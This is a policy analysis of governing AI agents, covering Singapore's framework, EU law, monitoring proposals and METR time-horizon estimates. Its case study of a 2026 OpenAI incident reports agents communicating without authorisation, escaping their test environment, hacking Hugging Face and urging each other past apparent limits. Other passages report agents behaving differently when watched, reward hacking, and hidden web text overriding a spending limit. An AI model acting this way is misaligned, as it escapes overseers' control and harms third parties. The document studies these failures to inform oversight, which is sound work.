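# Governing agentic AI: the case for continuous international monitoring and what it would track

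## What AI agents are and which rules apply to them now

An AI agent is an AI model with the tools, memory and permissions to carry out a task over many steps. For example, an agent can check the stockroom for office supplies, compare suppliers and place an order, while a chatbot would only answer a question about them. Agentic AI is the broader term for systems built from one or more agents. Businesses already use these systems to write software, answer customers and handle office paperwork.

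Most AI rules apply to a model or to a particular use of one, and many rely on a check before release. Some policymakers and researchers argue that this approach suits agents poorly, because what an agent does depends heavily on the tools and access it gets after release. They propose that an international body continuously collect evidence about agents, and that governments revise their rules as the evidence changes. Companies and national agencies already run parts of such a system, but no complete version exists.

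### One purchase, step by step

A small firm that sells candles by post is running out of boxes. The owner types an instruction to order more shipping boxes and spend no more than $300. Software passes this to an AI model, along with standing instructions about the firm and a list of available tools. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text, so it cannot check the stockroom or pay a supplier itself. It writes a request, in a format that other software can run, to look up shipping boxes in the stock database. The stock tool runs the query and returns a count of 40. The software adds this result to the text the model works from, and the model proposes searching one supplier's catalogue, then another's. Once it has the prices, it proposes ordering 500 boxes for $260.

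The owner has set the ordering tool to hold any purchase above $200 until a person approves it, so the software sends the owner a short request. Once the owner agrees, the tool submits the order and returns the supplier's confirmation to the model. The model then makes one more tool call to save the supplier's name and the delivery date to memory. The purchase took five tool calls and one approval, and each call followed the same cycle of proposal, action and result. The firm can record, delay or block a step after the model proposes it and before the software carries it out.

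Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority lists eight parts of an agent in version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Six make the agent work: the model, its instructions, its memory, its ability to plan, its tools, and the protocols (standard message formats) through which it communicates with tools and other agents. The other two are controls, which include access permissions and human approvals, and logging. They limit and record what the agent does. The original version, published four months earlier, listed only the first six as core components.

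An agent can also hand work to other agents. For the box order, one agent might count stock and another buy the boxes, with a third supervising both. Mistakes can then spread from one agent to the next. In an example from IMDA, one agent makes up an inventory figure and the agents that rely on it reorder far too much or too little.

Definitions of these terms vary. *Agentic AI* (2026), a policy paper from Inria, the French national institute for computer science, compares several, including one published in February 2026 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD reserves "agentic AI" for several co-ordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over extended periods, while IMDA also counts a system with a single agent. The box-buying agent works alone, so under the OECD's definition it would be an AI agent but not agentic AI, and a rule that used that definition would not cover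 it.

A developer builds the model or the agent, a deployer puts the agent to work, and a user gives it tasks. The candle firm is the deployer and its owner is the user. Several companies often share the developer's role. One may have trained the model, another may have built the purchasing product on top of it, and a third may run the tool that connects the agent to the supplier. If 5,000 boxes arrive, the fault could lie with any of these companies or with the owner's instruction. IMDA holds that the deploying organisation and the people who oversee the agent remain accountable for what it does, and it advises deployers to use contracts to divide duties with their suppliers.

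### Autonomy as a matter of degree

IMDA distinguishes two properties that are often both called "autonomy". An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Its autonomy, in IMDA's narrower sense, is how far it chooses its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The candle firm can increase or reduce either one without changing the model. An agent with read-only access to catalogues can only recommend boxes, however capable its model, while an agent with a much weaker model can spend the firm's money badly if it has the company's card. Computer-use agents have the widest action-space, because they operate a browser and a computer as a person would and do not need a purpose-built tool for each site.

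IMDA gives four levels of human involvement. At the strictest level, the owner reviews and approves every action. At the second, the agent and owner work together, and the agent needs approval at significant points, such as any payment. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount (the $200 setting in the example). At the loosest, the agent finishes the task alone and the owner may audit it afterwards.

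A model's ability still matters, because one that loses track after three steps can do little with a company card, while a stronger one can do more with the same permissions, including things nobody planned for. But much of the danger comes from access alone and doesn't require a more capable model. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe a hypothetical case similar to the box order. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's access. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because every action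 is recorded under a trusted agent's identity.

A limit is also more reliable when it is built into a tool than when it is only written in the prompt. In the candle firm, the $300 ceiling appears only in the owner's instruction. The model may misread it, or hidden text on a supplier's web page may lead the model to ignore it. The $200 approval rule is built into the ordering tool, so any order above $200 waits for approval whatever the model proposes. IMDA's newer version also distinguishes structural or rule-based controls from those that exist only in the prompt.

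### Which rules address agents

IMDA launched Singapore's framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026 for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. The framework advises organisations to limit risks in advance, keep people accountable, use technical controls and inform users. A firm that followed it would give a purchasing agent only the access its task requires and an identity tied to a responsible person or department. The firm would also require human approval before irreversible actions such as payments, test the agent before use and monitor it afterwards. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

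After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and a further update on 5 June. It added risks that arise when agents interact. It also added ways to notice when people are approving an agent's actions without properly checking them, such as tracking how often and how quickly they override the agent. It did not make anything compulsory.

In May, Sylvia Lim, a member of Singapore's parliament, asked the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) what would trigger a move from a voluntary code to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) named no trigger and said it would keep watching how sectors deploy agents and adjust the framework as necessary. In July, it told another member that the need for regulation depends on how a technology is deployed, the nature of the harm, and whether existing measures deal with it. When a third member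 asked in August about mandatory requirements for high-consequence deployments, MDDI referred him to the July answer. MDDI takes this position because it regards many of the risks from agents as extensions of existing ones, to which current guidelines and regulations already apply.

Singapore's government has kept adding to its advice. By October it was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). A week later it launched a starter kit for testing an agent's tool use, data access and decisions, according to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (2026). In November the country's cyber and digital agencies warned users of personal agents that they remain responsible for how they use them and, depending on the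 circumstances, may be liable for what the agents do, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026).

The six agencies' guidance, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is also non-binding. It is written for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, with separate recommendations for those who develop, sell or operate agents. It advises them never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the Australian Signals Directorate's own opening remark that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Either many operators already use agents in ways the guidance advises against, or they define "low-risk" loosely.

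The EU AI Act, by contrast, is law. It binds providers, who develop an AI system or model and put it on the EU market, and deployers, who use a system in their professional work. It bans some uses and imposes heavier duties on others that it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. An agent that screens job applicants therefore falls under the high-risk rules, while one that buys boxes does not, although the developer of the model inside it still has obligations. Because the Act was drafted around uses and models, it has no separate category for agents, which leaves gaps.

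*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) goes further and concludes that Singapore's is the only formal framework anywhere that explicitly addresses agentic AI, with nothing specific from the EU or the United States. The claim holds only if security guidance does not count, since two US agencies helped to write the May document. Even without rules specific to agents, privacy laws apply wherever an AI tool handles personal data, as Raji and Bashir point out. According to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*, the French, Spanish and British data-protection regulators have all published commentary on agents.

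China has had binding measures on generative AI services since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generated text, images and other content to the public, and they predate today's agents. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), is the fullest attempt to compare the Chinese, US, Singaporean and EU positions. It drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and arranges the material under ten principles, including least privilege, traceable identity and interruptibility. Bengio and colleagues judge that governance mechanisms for agents "are only just beginning to emerge".

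### Watching agents and revising rules

Singapore's framework includes the two ideas behind the case for international monitoring, but applies each within a single organisation. IMDA recommends monitoring agents continuously after deployment. It separately recommends "adaptive governance", meaning that an organisation should be able to understand new developments quickly and update its approach.

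For governments, continuous monitoring means collecting evidence about agents throughout their development and use, not only at one approval point. Adaptive governance means that a government or other authority revises its rules as evidence changes, following a procedure fixed in advance.

Monitoring and a procedure for reviewing rules can each exist without the other. Suppose the candle firm logs every order its agent places, but nobody is responsible for reconsidering the $200 limit. The logs could accumulate for years without the limit changing. Singapore's answer to Lim partly resembles this case. The ministry does monitor, and it revises its framework, but it named no finding that would oblige it to do so. If a regulator instead had to review such limits every January, using whatever complaints and surveys had come in, it would have a procedure but only sparse, old evidence. The six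 agencies recommend combining monitoring and review within a single organisation. An operator starts an agent with narrow access, evaluates it continuously, and widens or withdraws its autonomy according to the results.

A system that has both goes through five steps: observe, assess, decide, act and check. Thousands of firms, for example, could have purchasing agents and a $200 approval limit.

- **Observe.** Order logs from many firms show agents splitting large purchases into several orders of $190, none of which needs approval.
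- **Assess.** Analysts work out whether the pattern is real, how common it is and whether it has cost anyone money. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts who assess evidence but do not prescribe policy, has a role of this kind.
- **Decide.** Somebody with the authority to change the rule does so, and applies the limit to a week's total spending instead of to each order.
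- **Act.** Developers change the ordering tools, and deployers install the new version.
- **Check.** Fresh logs show whether the splitting has stopped. They may also show that owners, now facing five times as many approval requests, have begun to approve them unread.

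## Why one-off approval fits agents poorly

A check before release is useful as long as the product stays roughly the same afterward. People who think such checks fail for agents make five claims: companies change an agent's tools and permissions after approval, harm can occur during development, agents act faster than people can review, several parties share responsibility for one agent, and failures cross borders. Some of these claims apply equally to ordinary software, which makes them weak reasons to build something new for agents.

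Most of the evidence comes from one event in 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### What the EU AI Act checks before release

"One-off approval" slightly overstates what the EU AI Act requires. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most AI systems go on sale without a regulator's approval. The provider decides whether its system is high-risk, works out which duties apply and declares that it has met them. The Act requires an outside assessor only in limited circumstances. Even deciding whether a system is high-risk is hard. In a 2023 expert study of 106 uses of AI, nearly 40% did not fit conclusively into any risk category.

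Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report in stages. They notify the European Commission's AI Office when they expect a model in training to cross the Act's threshold for "systemic risk". Under a voluntary code of practice, which 24 developers have signed, they also submit a framework that explains how they will assess and reduce risks. By the time a model goes on the market, they must give the AI Office a report on that model, including its test results and safeguards.

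Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, and the code calls for developers to test models with tools attached and monitor them once they are on the market. The Act arguably includes monitoring already, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that companies do most of this work themselves and that regulators see the results only intermittently. They also argue that the Act rests on three assumptions that suit agents badly: that a system has clear boundaries at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party has a distinct role.

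The AI Office has limited capacity to fill the gap. It reportedly had 125 staff across six units in late 2025. METR, a research institute, has 30 people working solely on the risks of agents built on the most advanced models.

This criticism is of the EU AI Act's text and institutions, because the results of its high-risk duties for agents aren't known yet. Lawmakers have postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

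### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. In much of this training, the agents had no permission to use the internet or communicate with one another, but they found ways to do both. In July, during tests of hacking ability, they entered Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. The main dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

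| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices some of the messages and internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage that the agents caused |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes its repairs, and agents regain internet access the same day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
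| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its part |

*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported the next day that OpenAI had called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". In August, METR published an independent investigation that revealed its full scale. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

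The delay is the most useful part of this case for designing a monitoring system. OpenAI's staff saw part of the problem in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. They fixed the immediate fault and restarted the tests. When OpenAI later searched its training records, it found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. The company therefore already had much of the evidence, but it had improved its search tool with hindsight, so a search in June might have found less.

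The incident is limited as evidence. OpenAI had deliberately run the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) also points out that the agents kept running on OpenAI's own computers and did not copy themselves elsewhere. OpenAI could still stop them once it knew what they were doing.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, dated 21 September, to the incident. Drawing on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, the Panel places the activity between May and July, as OpenAI does, and states that no human directed the individual steps. It describes the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to loss of control, which means that people cannot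 dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. On this route, capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended. The Panel concludes that greater capability can help such agents find loopholes and conceal their actions, and that stopping the agents in this incident does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It made no recommendations and offered practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity only as options. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), goes further, claiming that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One incident is weak evidence for that, especially since the same press release gives neglect of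 basic cybersecurity as the default explanation.

### Tools and permissions change after approval

Suppose a regulator approves the candle firm's purchasing agent when it can only read suppliers' catalogues. A month later, the owner connects it to the company card and the firm's email account. The model and the purpose are the same, but the agent can now spend money and write to people in the firm's name. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only from combining the model with particular tools in a particular setting. Somebody therefore has to keep assessing the agent while it is in use.

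One small example comes from Anthropic, an AI developer that had its Claude model run a vending machine in its offices. The first attempt lost money, and a later version with improved models and oversight did much better. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it also gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The second trial at Anthropic would have been a poor basis for approving the system for use elsewhere.

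Ordinary software also changes after release, through updates and plug-ins, but the consequences of a change are harder to list in advance for an agent. An accounting program with access to email can do only what its programmers wrote for email, while an agent with the same access can take any email action its model generates.

EU law deals with part of this problem. If a company changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, the company takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must help it comply unless the provider had clearly ruled out such a change. This rule would not cover the candle firm, because giving a purchasing agent a company card does not change the agent's purpose. The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and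 terms of service, so a one-line disclaimer would not be enough. The guidelines would still classify an agent by its intended uses and take little account of how much it can access.

### Harm can occur before release

OpenAI had no plan to release the model mainly responsible for the incident, so a release check would not have applied to it. The agents were also undergoing the kind of test that release decisions depend on. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the models so it could measure their hacking ability and work out which safeguards its products would need. A law that only required more testing before release could create more of these situations.

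Ordinary software seldom causes harm in this way. A test version of a payroll program may write to a live database by mistake, but only because somebody connected the two. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses is a closer comparison, because regulators inspect its containment without waiting for a product. But a single inspection of OpenAI's test environment would probably not have been enough. The agents regained internet access on the day OpenAI finished its repairs, so a certificate issued that morning could have been wrong by evening.

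The EU's staged reporting covers part of development, because developers must notify the AI Office about certain models while the models are still in training. Officials learn from the notice that a powerful model is coming, but not what agents using it are doing during training. Separate rules determine whether a developer must report an incident at that stage.

Tests may also give false reassurance. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research in which agents appeared to follow instructions when they expected monitoring and behaved differently otherwise. Volkswagen's diesel cars also polluted less in emissions tests than on the road, but engineers had programmed them to do so. An agent can develop such a difference without anyone planning it, and reading the developer's code might not reveal it.

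### Agents act faster than people can review

The incident supports this claim less than it first appears to, because people had time to act. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came 68 days after the first unauthorised message, and staff had noticed some of the activity within about two weeks. But the warning did not reach anyone who both understood it and could stop the tests.

The volume of activity was a bigger obstacle. A reviewer who spent one minute on each of 70,000 messages and files would need about 29 working weeks. Some decisions were also fast. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent paused because an action against Hugging Face appeared unauthorised. Another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. A human supervisor would have had to notice the exchange, understand it and intervene within that time.

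Fast software is not new. In 2012 a faulty trading program cost Knight Capital, an American broker, more than $400 million in under an hour, and stock exchanges use automatic halts because people cannot react quickly enough. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view of attacks that use agents, judging by the title of its guidance, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Agents add the ability to make a long series of varied decisions at that speed, so a simple limit on price or quantity may not catch the harmful ones.

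OpenAI concludes that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, likewise call for the EU to adopt a real-time monitoring strategy for agents in cyberspace. The AI Act takes an older approach and requires providers of high-risk systems to include a stop button or something similar. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this requires somebody to know in advance which events should lead to a stop. The system also needs a safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has sent a payment or deleted a file. They also find that although the provider must design ways for people to oversee the system, the deployer has no clear duty to use them.

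### Responsibility is split and failures cross borders

Three or four companies may have contributed to the candle firm's agent, each with different knowledge of it. The model's developer knows most about the model, while the firm knows what the agent can access and is supposed to do. Gardhouse and colleagues find that, under the Act, the company that builds the agent is expected to explain its limits and make its failures detectable, but the model's developer does not have to disclose enough information to make that possible. Enforcement is also split between national authorities, which supervise most high-risk systems, and the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models and takes over when one company makes both the model and the system.

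Long supply chains are normal in software, so few of the problems they cause are unique to agents. But agents make it harder to work out afterwards what went wrong, because the same model with the same tools may take different steps each time.

The incident gives this claim little support. OpenAI trained the model, built the test and ran the agents, so responsibility was about as concentrated as it ever is, even if weaknesses in other companies' systems played a part. The information still didn't get from one team to another, so it is hard to be confident that warnings would get from one company to another when each has lawyers and competitors to consider.

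The Panel argues that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in, and OpenAI knew that its agents had behaved oddly. OpenAI confirmed the connection five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. An outside body with both pieces of information might have matched them sooner, but only if OpenAI had passed on what one of its teams saw in May. Both companies are based in the United States, so the incident is better evidence of failures between companies than between countries.

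### Liability and existing law as alternatives

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the idea that agents need a new kind of governance. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. The company gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the limits weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. OpenAI's own figures fit this reading. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Tucker and colleagues see liability for corporate misconduct as sufficient reason to act, without anyone having to accept a disputed theory about catastrophe.

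Tucker and colleagues also object to the Panel's language. They quote a passage in which agents "willingly" take a risk for the good of the group, although the Panel states that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour. They regard an agent's written reasoning as plausible text that reveals no intentions. Their criticism of that passage is fair, but the case for monitoring does not depend on whether agents have intentions, because a regulator can count how often agents leave a test environment either way.

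In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) also argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel had not made clear how it secures its independence. The Panel says that its members serve in a personal capacity and that the UN does not review or approve their findings.

The Panel had already discussed liability in the brief. In a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, it accepts tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm, as an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs, and notes that the prospect of paying can encourage companies to prevent harm. But it sees difficulties in applying tort law to advanced AI, because it may be hard to prove what caused a loss or define reasonable care, and some losses may be too large for a single firm to cover.

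None of these difficulties is very serious in the OpenAI case. One company ran the agents and has admitted it, the Panel itself thinks basic precautions were missing, and the incident did no great damage. Tucker and colleagues have therefore chosen a case that favours their argument. The Panel's objections are stronger when an agent contains parts from several companies, or when the damage is enormous.

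Timing is a problem for liability even in this case. For most of the period between 12 May and early July, when a warning would have been most useful, the agents had harmed nobody outside OpenAI, so there was no victim who could sue. Hugging Face could not have known whom to sue until OpenAI came forward. The best argument for relying on liability is that a company that expected to pay heavily for such harm might have watched its agents more closely from the start. But even an alarming incident produces little compensation if it causes little damage.

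*Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security post from the non-profit Partnership on AI, makes the separate argument that international law already covers agents. Under existing law, states may not use agents to violate another state's sovereignty or interfere coercively in its affairs. They arguably must also take care that agents developed on their territory do not harm people elsewhere. Human rights treaties require states to protect people from abuses by others, and under UN principles, companies should identify and prevent harm to human rights.

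The post acknowledges that no central body enforces these duties and that the principles for companies are voluntary. It also acknowledges that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that states usually answer only for harm they could have foreseen. The post recommends tests before and after deployment and systems that detect failures, so its position is closer to the case for monitoring than its emphasis on existing law suggests. Monitoring would also make existing law easier to apply, because after a well-documented incident, a government or developer would find it harder to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

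### Which claims survive

The claims about changing permissions and about harm during development both hold up, and both are reasons to collect evidence at more than one point. A detailed public record supports the claim about development, but it covers only one company, which had deliberately lowered its safeguards. The claim about permissions is based mostly on reasoning about how agents work, with a vending machine as an illustration.

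The claim about speed holds in a narrower form, as a reason for automatic limits inside the systems of the companies that run agents. An international body that received reports days or weeks later could not intervene within six minutes, but it could check whether companies have such limits and whether they work.

Split responsibility is a real problem, but it is common in software, and clearer duties and better records would deal with much of it. Liability is a useful complement because it gives companies a motive to keep those records.

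It is also ordinary for failures to cross borders, but this is the only one of the five claims that specifically supports international monitoring. The OpenAI incident does not settle whether monitoring needs to be international, because an American regulator with access to OpenAI's records and enough staff to read them could in principle have caught it in May.

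## Measuring what agents can do and whether safeguards hold

A regulator with full access to a developer's records would still have to decide what to measure. It needs to measure at least how difficult a task an agent can complete and whether the agent stays within the limits people set for it. The regulator can't infer much about one from the other. A purchasing agent might handle a month of orders within budget, or bungle a single order and overspend on it.

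Researchers have a widely used method for measuring what agents can do, though the newest models are near the limit of what it can measure. They have no common scale for how well safeguards hold.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would take. METR, the institute that investigated the Hugging Face incident, has used this measure since Kwa, West and colleagues proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent with a two-hour horizon typically finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

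METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, so METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
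2. METR runs the agent on each task six times, with a limit on time and on how much text the model can process. Software scores the results. People then check suspicious runs, because agents sometimes satisfy the scoring software without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% horizon.

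The curve is a logistic function, which can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^k}$$

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *H* is the 50% horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm is easier to see in an equivalent form, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = k(\ln H - \ln t)$, which is a straight line in $\ln t$. Fitting the curve means finding the *H* and *k* that best match the agent's successes and failures.

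Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks at each of five lengths, running each task six times, for 60 runs per length. These results are invented so that the curve fits exactly.

| Human time | Successful runs out of 60 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 48 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 40 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 30 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 12 | 20% |

Here *H* is two hours and *k* is 1. For a four-hour task, *t/H* is 2, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 2), or one third, as in the table.

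The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. At 80%, $(t/H)^k$ equals one quarter, so the horizon is $H \times 4^{-1/k}$. For this agent it is 30 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. At 99% it would be 73 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

Real agents show similar gaps. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 55 minutes for 50% success and 20 minutes for 80%, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). For GPT-5, from August 2025, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, as cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). GPT-5's 50% horizon was about two and a half times as long as Claude's, but its 80% horizon was only a quarter longer. This pair may be unusual, since METR finds that the two horizons have followed very similar trends across models.

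Curves other than the logistic would give somewhat different answers. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines a simpler model, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in each minute. Under that model, an agent that succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks would succeed on 80% of tasks that take about 39 minutes.

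A 50% success rate can also be an average across tasks with very different success rates. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. An agent with the same horizon could therefore be reliable for one firm and useless for another, depending on which group of tasks the firm's work resembled.

### The newest estimates and their errors

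In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Estimates for the newest models depend most on these long tasks, so they are the least certain. In March *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours.

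On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no error range for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, so the "week" is partly a judgement of how long a person would need.

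The choice of tasks often makes horizon estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, according to METR (2026), because a few kinds of task can dominate at a given length. *How to game the METR plot* gives an early example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at just under an hour. The model had failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. Only 14 samples covered the range from one to four hours.

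The human task times add further error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Timing errors as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing the rate of growth. An error that grows with task length would be an exception. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

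Kwa and colleagues originally found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024. The Scientific Panel's first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026), gives a range of four to seven months for certain software tasks and attributes it to one study. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about elevenfold, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. That difference matters to anyone timing a law. The November figure of 3.6 months is slightly faster than the Panel's range.

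However, time horizons can double steadily while ability improves unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Two-minute and 30-minute tasks turned out to be almost equally hard for AI, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend is still more dependable than any one model's horizon, but a monitor should publish the underlying success rates alongside both.

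### Realistic conditions

METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can check the answers. Most jobs involve other people, unwritten background knowledge and results that can't be scored automatically. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, rather than what an experienced employee could.

Automatic scoring can also overstate an agent's abilities. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real problems from software projects, and its solutions passed the maintainers' automatic tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). Reviewers read 15 of the solutions and found none that a maintainer could have accepted unchanged. Newer models also do worse outside standard tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets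 for its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's work "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been clearly below it. METR has few such tasks, so it can't yet say how fast models are improving on them.

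OpenAI has measured how often its agents complete research tasks that its staff delegate to them. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Staff also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better choices.

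These rates allow a rough comparison with METR's figures. If three and six hours represent the task lengths in the two groups, the formula gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the October figure of 17 minutes is close to the 16 minutes that Ramez Naam, an author and investor, calculated for OpenAI.

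Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on an index of other tests, and because some of the tasks that staff delegate may be impossible for anyone. He discusses both objections. The direction of the gap is much harder to dispute, since METR, Epoch AI and OpenAI have each found it in their own work.

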